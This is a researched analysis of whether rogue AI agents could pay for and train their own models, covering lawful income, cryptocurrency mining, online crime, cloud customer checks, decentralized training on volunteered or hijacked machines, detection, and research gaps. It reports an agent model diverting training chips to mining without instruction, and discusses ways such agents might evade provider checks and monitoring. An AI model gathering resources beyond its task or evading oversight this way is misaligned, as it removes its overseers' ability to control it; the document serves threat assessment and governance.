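Andon Labs tests business skills in a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Agents have done worse with real businesses. A shop run by an agent called Luna lost about $39,000 in five months.

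An income of $10,000 a year per agent therefore looks optimistic on present evidence. The agents would also have to pay for their own inference. At $2.74 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs $192,000 a year, so it would take the income of 20 agents to rent one. If 1,000 agents shared 20 servers, they would have about $6 million a year left. Finding customers for 1,000 agents would be much harder than running them, and nobody has shown a group of agents earning anything like this sum.

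### Cryptocurrency mining and online crime

Agents could in principle earn money without customers by mining cryptocurrency, which means being paid to run calculations that keep a currency's records secure. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an Alibaba agent model called ROME, reports that during reinforcement learning the agent diverted chips from training to mining without being told to. Alibaba's researchers found out after the company's cloud firewall raised security alerts about their training servers.

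The case is good evidence that an agent can start gathering money or resources that its task doesn't call for, but poor evidence that mining would pay for much. The chips and electricity were Alibaba's, and the paper gives no figure for earnings. Mining on graphics chips became far less profitable in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined on them, stopped using mining. A good graphics card has since earned around a dollar a day or less, while an H100 costs $66 a day to rent, so agents would lose money by mining on rented chips.

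Mining cryptocurrency on stolen computing power is profitable only because the victim pays for it. The security company Sysdig estimated that one criminal group it studied in 2022 had mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency while running up $430,000 in its victims' cloud bills. An AI population with access to that much computing power would gain more by running models on it.

Online crime has brought in much larger sums. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024. The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware, which locks up victims' data until they pay, brought in about $814 million that year. Thousands of criminals shared these totals, so the amounts taken by single groups are a better comparison. US prosecutors say that the ransomware group LockBit collected at least $500 million in under five years. In the largest theft of its kind,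 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

One year of LockBit's takings would have paid for Arcee's whole project about five times over, and the Bybit theft exceeded the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. These sums are upper limits for a rogue population, because the people who took the money were experienced and some were protected by a state. Criminals also have trouble spending such sums on anything that requires a contract.

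### Why a large cluster attracts attention

Renting one server for a week is an ordinary purchase, but pretraining requires hundreds of servers in one place, connected by special fast links, for weeks at a time. Few providers have a cluster of 2,048 chips to spare. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a fixed contract as sold out from February to April 2026. According to the same document, contracts of three months or longer typically require a quarter of the payment in advance. A provider that commits millions of dollars' worth of chips to one customer will want to know who the customer is and whether it can pay.

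The provider can also recognise a training run without reading any of the customer's data, because thousands of chips run at nearly full power day and night, exchange data at regular intervals and all stop together when one fails. If the provider became suspicious and closed the account halfway through, the agents could continue from a saved copy of the model only if they found another cluster of similar size.

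A rogue population could hardly keep a training run the size of Grok 4's secret. Epoch estimates that Grok 4's run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Spread over 90 days, that is a constant 144 megawatts, which only a few known data centres can supply to one job. Even with a stolen billion dollars, the population might find nobody able to sell it that much computing.

Small rentals scattered across many providers would be less noticeable, but the slow connections between them make training much harder.

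### Customer checks at cloud providers

No general American rule requires cloud companies to verify every customer who rents a large cluster. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The consultation closed that April. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the department as processing the responses.

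A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the receiving data centre will give "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centres count as one. A cluster like DeepSeek's would have nearly three times that much computing power.

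This rule classifies customers by where their headquarters are. A rogue population has none, but the rule could still hinder the agents. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chip exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, and they must treat missing information as a warning sign. A customer that could not name its owners would therefore be a problem for the provider, whatever country it claimed to be from.

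Nvidia has its own controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that the company has more than halved its list of authorised buyers in Asia and requires providers in Southeast Asia to use tracking software if they want to become its partners.

The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that wider checks would threaten privacy and discourage legitimate work, partly because regulators would struggle to tell risky uses from routine ones. That is a serious objection to checking everyone who uses an AI service, but it has less force for customers who use clusters of thousands of chips, since they are few and already sign large contracts.

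Checks that only require documents would not stop agents that had found a person or company to sign for them, but that person or company would then legally control the cluster.

### What each budget buys

According to a rule of thumb from a 2022 DeepMind paper, training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Training a model with N parameters, all active, then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The table assumes that a third of the money pays for the final run, about the share at Arcee, and that each H100 costs $2.74 an hour and achieves 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

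| Total budget | FLOP in the final run | Model size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1.3 × 10²² | 10 billion | 4% of GPT-3 (2020) |
| $1 million | 1.3 × 10²³ | 33 billion | 40% of GPT-3 |
| $10 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 105 billion | about the same as Trinity Large |
| $100 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 330 billion | four times DeepSeek-V3 |
| $1 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1 trillion | a quarter of Grok 4 |

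The comparisons cover only compute. Training methods have improved since 2020, so a population could now make a better model than GPT-3 with the same FLOP. If it earned the optimistic $6 million a year from lawful work, it could pay for a run like Trinity Large's after saving for almost two years. A gang as successful as LockBit could pay for the run in the $100 million row every year. Only a theft as large as the Bybit hack would pay for the run in the last row, which is close to Epoch's speculative compute estimate for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025.

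At every one of these levels except perhaps the last, agents can download better weights for free than they could train themselves, even for small models. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 series on about 36 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much data takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $3.3 million of H100 time at the speed of a well-run project. Agents with $100,000 could not afford that run, but they can download the weights in a few minutes.

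Continuing the pretraining of an open model costs much less than pretraining one from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that developers used about 76,000 chip-hours to make a Southeast Asian version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama by training it on another 200 billion tokens and on instruction examples. That much computing would cost roughly $230,000 at this autumn's prices. A population that needed knowledge missing from open models could add it this way.

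If developers stopped publishing weights, pretraining would be more attractive but still a weak option, because a new model would be worth having only if it beat the last good open one. Arcee's $20 million budget for Trinity Large would not have been enough to beat the best open models of its time. The same money would rent about 830 H100s for a year, enough for more than 100 eight-chip servers, each running a model the size of Mistral Large 4.

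## Could it train on volunteered or hijacked machines?

Pretraining is expensive and hard to hide, largely because it needs thousands of chips in one place. Agents could avoid this if they could train a model on machines scattered across homes, offices and small data centres, which volunteers lent them or they secretly hijacked. Several start-ups already train models over the ordinary internet, though on a much smaller scale than the leading laboratories.

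### Why ordinary training fails over home connections

In the simplest form of large-scale training, each machine holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of a batch of text. The machines then average their gradients, so that every copy changes in the same way. A gradient contains one number for each weight, which means that the machines exchange as much data as the whole model contains after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3 if each machine could upload 60 million bits a second, a typical speed for a home connection:

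- updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch = about 235,000
- data per update, sending and receiving: 2 × 671 billion numbers × 32 bits = 43 trillion bits
- time per update: 43 trillion ÷ 60 million = about 8 days
- whole run: 235,000 × 8 days = about 5,000 years

More machines would not shorten the exchange, because each would still have to send and receive a full gradient. At this speed, the machines could complete an exchange within ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters.

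Home machines also go offline without warning. Ordinary training software assumes a fixed set of machines, so when one drops out, the whole run stops and has to restart from a saved copy.

### Fewer and smaller updates

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. It repeats four steps:

1. Every node (a machine or a group of machines in one place) starts with the same weights.
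2. Each node trains its copy alone for many batches, known as inner steps.
3. Each node calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The nodes average these changes and apply the result to the shared model.

DiLoCo used up to 500 inner steps between synchronizations, which cut the data sent by a factor of up to 500 with only a small loss of quality.

The nodes can also make each update smaller. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. Its software sent the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, instead of 32 bits for a full number. This made updates (4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14), or about 146, times smaller. Each node kept a record of what it had left out and added it to later updates, so small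 changes were delayed but not lost.

With 30 inner steps and this compression, data transfer would take a little over one year instead of 5,000. Faster connections would shorten it further, and a method called Streaming DiLoCo avoids much of the remaining delay by sending one part of the model while training continues.

These savings make the final model somewhat worse than one trained in one place, because it is an average of copies that drifted apart while training separately. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that a run on eight nodes needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run on one node to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in nodes had the same effect, a run on 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much (1.5^4.4).

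Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost well-funded developers about three times as much on small groups of data-centre chips linked by ordinary internet connections as in a single cluster. This estimate extrapolates a long way from the experiments behind it, which used at most 16 copies of models with at most 16 billion parameters.

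### Splitting the model between machines

Memory is still a problem with DiLoCo, because each node has to hold the entire model. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,100 GB of memory, so Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, a newer and larger Nvidia chip than the H100. A server like that is worth several hundred thousand dollars.

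To use gaming cards, developers have to divide the model itself. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the machine holding the next few. Corrections travel back through the machines in reverse order. The method works better for large models. If the layers become twice as wide, each machine sends twice as much data but does four times as much computation, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting for the network. Researchers call this relationship the square-cube law.

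The start-up Pluralis Research did this in 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold. Several machines held copies of each stage and kept them similar by averaging 5% of the weights at a time, without pausing the training. Separate programs sent each piece of text along the fastest available route and avoided machines that had failed.

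In smaller tests, the method still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed. Training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed the averaging.

### Scattered reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and a machine can do that alone with a copy of the model and send back only text. The copy can be a few updates old, so the machine can keep working while it downloads the next version.

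Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 in 2025, starting from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes generated attempts, and together they used four times as much computing power as the machines that updated the weights.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They caution that the cause could be a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the use of scattered machines.

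A rogue population could start from a good open-weight model in the same way. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model fits on a good gaming card. Many more machines could therefore generate attempts than could help with pretraining. The agents would still need tasks that a program can check and a few stronger servers to update the weights.

### What the largest runs have produced

The next table lists the main public pretraining runs over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The FLOP figure for Consilience, a model from the start-up Nous Research, comes from the usual formula.

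| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Participants | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 14 approved nodes with 8 H100s each | 32.7% on MMLU |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | approved nodes only | 24.2% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | at least 70 in total, about 17 at a time | 67.1% on MMLU |
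| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 outside nodes in total, about 60 at a time | training error close to that of a centralized run |

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. Its nodes alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Meta trained Llama-2-70B in an ordinary cluster on almost twice as many tokens, and it scored 65.6% on MMLU in the same tests.

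But Llama 2 dates from 2023. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on the MATH competition problems, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored over 80% on problems from the same collection. The test settings differed, but not enough to explain a gap that large. A rogue population that repeated the Covenant run would end up with a model much weaker than those it could download.

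One company, 0G Labs (2026), which sells decentralized computing, said in a press release that it had trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025 and would now retrain it in public. But more parameters don't necessarily mean a larger training run, because the size of a run also depends on the number of tokens. In May 2026, Rahman still listed Covenant-72B as the largest published run using DiLoCo-type methods.

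The Pluralis run is closer to what a population with ordinary machines could attempt. Avraham and colleagues report that it processed a steady 170,000 tokens a second, at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. By their figures, the pooled machines had the peak speed of about 40 H100s, and about 26 H100s in one data centre could have done the same work. Renting those 26 for the 40-day run would cost roughly $68,000 at this autumn's price of $2.74 an hour each. Pluralis also supplied 44 of the machines, including all those that held the first and last stages.

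### How far this is from the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models such as Grok 4. The computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. Epoch considered frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubted that anyone would gather enough chips for it this decade.

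The latest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect had finished about 16 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing.

There are certainly enough chips in the world. Epoch counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2% of them in any one data centre. How many of these a decentralized project could attract is much less certain. Epoch's cautious comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and in 100 days at that speed it would perform:

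- 2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about what developers used for GPT-4's generation of models. After the sixfold penalty for using many nodes, the run would be equivalent to a centralized one of 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting the figure directly, because protein simulation and model training use chips differently. The peak also came early in the coronavirus pandemic, when the public had an unusually strong reason to help.

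Epoch's more generous comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But miners bought that equipment because it earned them money, and a rogue population would have to offer a similar return.

### Recruiting volunteers

Pluralis had more volunteers than it could use. Over the run, 612 different clients, counted by internet address, asked to join, and 208 got in at least once. Pluralis turned most requests away because it limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time. Those that got in typically waited almost six hours.

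This shows that a project can find a few hundred enthusiasts with good hardware. Pluralis required a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM and a download speed of 200 Mbps, which ruled out most home computers. Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, but it had a medical purpose, university backing and much lower requirements.

Few people would knowingly help a rogue population. Agents could pose as a start-up, since volunteers rarely meet the organisers of such projects, but the agents would then have to provide what volunteers expect in return. Volunteers often expect the finished model, which the Covenant team published. If the agents did the same, everyone else would gain the new capability too. Pluralis wants contributors to share ownership of the model instead, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes its method, which is meant to stop any participant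 from assembling the complete weights. Agents that merely joined such a run could not take the model with them.

Paying for home computers might not save money either. An RTX 4090 gaming card has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed. If owners wanted 35 cents an hour per card, six cards would cost $2.10 an hour. At 63% efficiency, doing the work of one H100 would cost $3.33, compared with $2.74 for the H100 itself. Paying owners would make sense only if they accepted much less, or if no data centre would rent to the agents.

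### What hijacked machines have been used for

Criminals have assembled botnets of hijacked devices far larger than any volunteer training project. According to the US Justice Department, the 911 S5 botnet operated from 2014 to 2022 and included computers at more than 19 million IP addresses. Its owner sold other criminals access to the victims' internet connections, a use that needs hardly any computing power. The Mirai botnet infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices at its peak in 2016 and flooded websites with traffic.

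The Smominru botnet used its victims' processors to mine cryptocurrency. In January 2018 the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines and estimated the income at about $8,500 a day, or less than two cents a machine. It was still spreading in August 2019, when another company, Guardicore, counted 90,000 new infections in a month. A botnet can therefore last for years while the machines in it keep changing.

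Criminals have also mined cryptocurrency on data-centre chips. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that intruders had taken over hundreds of computing clusters used for AI work, and had controlled some of them for about seven months. In May 2020, operators of several European supercomputers took them offline after break-ins, at least some of which appeared to be for mining.

Captured clusters would be far more useful for training than household devices. Covenant-72B needed about 17 eight-chip servers at a time for at least 80 days, judging by its batch size and the length of each round, and criminals held some of the clusters in Oligo's report for longer than that. But a training run keeps every chip busy, so the owners would probably notice slower jobs or higher bills. One rented server with eight H100s adds almost $16,000 to a monthly bill. Agents that held such a server could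 fine-tune an open-weight model on it without coordinating with any other machine, and would probably gain more from that than from a distributed training run.

### What a million weak devices would contribute

Suppose the agents controlled a million TV boxes and similar devices, with these characteristics:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Peak speed of each device | 20 billion FLOP per second |
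| Share of the time it is available | 50% |
| Share of peak speed it reaches in training | 20% |
| Memory free for training | 1 GB |
| Upload speed | 20 million bits per second |

The peak speed follows from Anthropic's estimate that the two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet equal at most 40 H100s. The other values are guesses, and fairly generous ones. Together they give:

- combined speed: 1 million × 20 billion × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second
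- in 100 days: 2 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds = 1.7 × 10²² FLOP

Five H100s in a well-run cluster would do the same amount of computation for about $33,000. That amount is a little over half of what was used to train Pluralis-8B, before accounting for any efficiency lost by dividing the work among so many machines.

Memory would be a worse problem. At 16 bytes per weight, a device with 1 GB of memory can hold about 62 million weights, so a single copy of Pluralis-8B would need 138 devices. One layer of that model has more than 200 million weights and would need at least four devices. Splitting a layer requires the devices to exchange data constantly in the middle of each calculation, and data centres normally confine such exchanges to chips in the same server.

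Even if the agents solved that problem, training on one passage of 4,096 tokens would take each device 77 seconds at peak speed, so the passage would need almost three hours to get through all 138 devices. If each device had a 1% chance of dropping out in that time, the chance of all of them staying online would be only 0.99¹³⁸, or 25%. Upload speed would hardly matter by comparison, because a device could send its results to the next one in under a second with the compression Pluralis used.

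A much smaller number of powerful machines would contribute more. If 10,000 gaming computers with RTX 4090 cards were available 30% of the time and ran at 22% of peak speed, roughly what the Pluralis machines achieved, they would perform about 9 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days. That is over 50 times as much as the million boxes would perform and nearly twice as much as Covenant-72B needed. But their owners would be more likely to notice, because each card uses up to 450 watts and its fans are loud at full load.

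### Why mining tolerates unreliable machines

Mining cryptocurrency means making a huge number of independent guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle. If a machine goes offline, only its current guess is lost and the other machines are unaffected. Each machine needs very little data from the network, and anyone can check a correct guess almost instantly. Half a million unreliable computers that are each online for half the day can therefore earn about as much as 250,000 that are always on.

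In training, each update builds on the previous one, so a machine that returns after a break must download the current weights before it can help. In the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days, and new arrivals downloaded the model while they waited in a queue. A botnet of household devices could lose and gain that many machines in minutes.

Unlike a wrong guess in mining, which does no harm, a faulty machine's update can damage the shared model. The Covenant network therefore tested a sample of the updates to see whether each one reduced the model's errors, and it limited the influence of unusually large updates. These tests also use computing power. A population training on other people's machines would need similar checks, because a defender who regained control of some machines could use them to send back harmful updates.

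### Detecting and stopping such a run

Much of the thinking on how governments could monitor AI development assumes that large training runs happen in large data centres. Detection there looks promising. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply and looked for the regular rhythm of training. Their method detected at least 96% of runs whose operators didn't try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

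No single meter covers a training run spread across a thousand homes. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that one node in a scattered run can look the same as a machine doing non-AI work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed methods keep scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means within a decade.

Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic and more from AI chip registers, whistleblower rewards, inspections and ordinary intelligence work. He was thinking of training by companies and governments. A register would do less against a rogue population that used hijacked machines, because each chip would still be where the register listed it, with its lawful owner. The owners and the security companies that track botnets would be more likely to raise the alarm.

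The network as a whole is also easier to find than any one machine in it. New machines need a way to locate the others, and an investigator can often use the same method. Pluralis, for example, monitored its own training run with a program that joined the network as an ordinary participant and read the information the machines shared about themselves. A project that recruits volunteers publicly is even easier to find because it has to tell them how to join.

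Stopping the run could be harder than finding it. Kryś and colleagues point out that a network with no central control would have no obvious place to intervene, but they knew of no training system in 2025 that was fully decentralized. Pluralis's network still depended on a single service to admit machines and renew their credentials, and the Covenant run depended on a validator to choose which updates to accept. If a rogue population copied either design, authorities could halt its training by seizing one service, at least until the agents set up another. The agents would still have any weights they had already saved.

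## Could its own research make up for scarce computing power?

A population that can't gather enough chips for a large training run could look for training methods that need fewer. This kind of research accounts for a large part of the leading laboratories' progress. Researchers disagree about whether agents with little hardware could do enough of this research to keep up.

### The case that rogue agents would fall behind

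Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, made the best-known argument against the agents' prospects in an online debate in 2024. He wrote that rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly face attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. If they grew enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool the police as well. Ngo accepted that superintelligent agents could do all this, but he doubted that agents of roughly human ability could. He worried more about the millions of models that companies would be running on sensitive work, including AI research.

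Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed that computing power was probably a problem for the agents. But he thought they would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human group has ever had, and no employees for a government to track. He worried mainly that if people one day wanted to slow AI development, rogue agents would carry on regardless. He guessed that powerful AIs at large could make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work. Ngo replied that more labour would make the agents easier to detect, and that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also severely restrict the agents.

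Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, had started the debate with an essay on autonomous replication. He pointed out that the agents would not have to match the laboratories' pace if the laboratories had paused. His concern was how long the agents would need to become dangerous. Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, thought it might be very hard to shut down every rogue operation, but he would be surprised if the agents could compete with developers who had many more chips.

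### How fast the gap would grow

A short calculation shows how strong Ngo's argument is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, and that training methods become about three times as efficient. Taking fivefold growth in compute:

- frontier: 5 × 3 = 15 times as much effective compute each year
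- population with fixed hardware that copies every new method: 1 × 3 = 3 times as much
- gap between them: 15 ÷ 3 = 5 times wider each year

Cunningham and colleagues also use Epoch AI's data to estimate how capability responds to compute. Their figure implies that the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles. Fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute should add about 17.6 points a year, reasonably close to the frontier's recent gain of about 15. The next table applies the same rule to other cases.

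| Case | Frontier's yearly growth | Population's yearly growth | Yearly change in the gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hardware, all methods published | 15× | 3× | +10.5 |
| Fixed hardware, half the progress secret | 15× | 1.7× | +14 |
| Fixed hardware, all methods secret | 15× | 1× | +17.6 |
| Hardware doubles each year, all methods published | 15× | 6× | +6 |
| Hardware grows fivefold, all methods published | 15× | 15× | 0 |
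| Frontier paused, outsiders still publish methods | 1× | 3× | −7.1 |

The table compares models that each side trains for itself. A population that downloads open-weight models can stay a few months behind the frontier without doing any research, as long as developers keep publishing them.

If laboratories published everything, the gap would grow at the same rate whether methods improved threefold or tenfold a year, because both sides would gain equally. If laboratories kept half of the progress secret, the gap would grow about 8.7-fold a year with threefold progress and about 16-fold with tenfold progress.

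Keeping up through hardware alone would require computing power to grow fivefold every year. A population that started with $6 million a year for computing would need $30 million the next year and $3.75 billion three years after that, unless chips became cheaper. A better model might earn more money, which would pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include such loops in their analysis, but laboratories benefit from them too. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and much of the rest of their spending is covered by investors, which a rogue population would not have.

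### Estimates of yearly efficiency gains

Researchers usually infer efficiency gains from how much less training compute a new model needs to match an old one. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates, which differ partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover post-training as well:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024): threefold a year for pretraining
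- *Forecasting AI time horizon under compute slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025): 3.5-fold for the whole development process
- *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026): tenfold for the whole process
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025): 1.5-fold for small pretraining runs and 2.5-fold at frontier scale

Gundlach and colleagues' result is the most important one for a rogue population because it suggests that copied methods would help small training runs much less than large ones. Over ten years, 1.5-fold annual progress compounds to a 58-fold gain, and 2.5-fold annual progress to more than 9,500-fold.

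By one estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Researchers tested important inventions from that period on small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so a small run gets only part of the benefit.

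With these figures, the frontier's effective compute would grow 5 × 2.5 = 12.5-fold a year, while a population with a small, fixed amount of hardware would see its effective compute grow 1.5-fold. The gap would widen 8.3-fold a year instead of fivefold.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. A population in this position could discover excellent methods and gain no capability from them.

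They also give a reason the pattern might not hold for a population with few chips. Laboratories have been scaling up quickly, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips would look for methods that suit small runs, as some academic groups already do. A rogue population would have a strong incentive to do the same. It is hard to say how much it would find, because the industry has put less effort into this kind of research.

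### What research needs besides researchers

Greenblatt's point about labour depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which methods improve. On the right:

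- A is the current quality of the methods. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.
- F combines K, the compute available for experiments, with L, the amount of research labour.
- λ is at most 1. If it is lower, doubling the research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

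The form of F depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If σ is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, for example when researchers design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. If σ = 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute contributes nothing.

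The next table shows the research effort, F, of a population with a thousandth of a laboratory's experimental compute, if compute and labour have equal weight in the formula.

| σ | With as much labour as the laboratory | With ten times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 33% of the laboratory's effort | 324% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If σ is as high as 2.58, a large enough population could do more research than a laboratory with a thousand times as many chips. If σ is 0.5, the population would make almost no progress, even with ten times the labour.

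### Attempts to measure the bottleneck

The 2.58 in the table is one of two estimates by Whitfill and Wu. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers can replace each other, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result. They did, which gave the estimate of 2.58.

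But larger models may also need larger experiments, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a frontier one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, replacing K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

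Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The data cover only four companies, staff numbers include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together some salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. It would matter little if the true ratio was constant but not a third, but if it varied, both estimates could be wrong, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings on substitution inconclusive.

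A rogue population's labour consists of AI agents, which also need chips. If it has a thousandth of a laboratory's chips and uses them the same way, it can run a thousandth of the experiments and has a thousandth of the AI labour. Under this formula, that gives it a thousandth of the research effort, whatever the value of σ, and the laboratory has human researchers as well.

The population could have plenty of labour but little compute for experiments only if its machines were good for running agents and bad for training. Scattered gaming computers fit this description, but the agents they could run would be weaker than a laboratory's, and that weakness might matter more in research than the number of agents.

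Small research groups are at somewhat less of a disadvantage than their size suggests, because large groups duplicate more work. If progress grew with the square root of research effort (λ = 0.5), a group with a thousandth of a laboratory's effort would progress at about 3% of the laboratory's speed. If the laboratory tripled the efficiency of its methods in a year, the group would improve its own by about 3.5%. It would gain far more by copying published methods. A group that is behind should also find ideas more easily, but others have probably already published the easiest ones.

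*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes two ways better technology adds to research. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research work, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, the tasks are complements, so doing more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If a population had no human researchers and its agents could not do some essential task, such as choosing which results to trust, greater efficiency alone would therefore help it little. The model leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so its results are probably too optimistic for agents with few chips.

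### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the loop from better methods to better agents and back would accelerate by itself, with no growth in staff or hardware. They emphasise that automating all AI research would not be enough, because good ideas might become harder to find faster than the agents improved. Their test multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5

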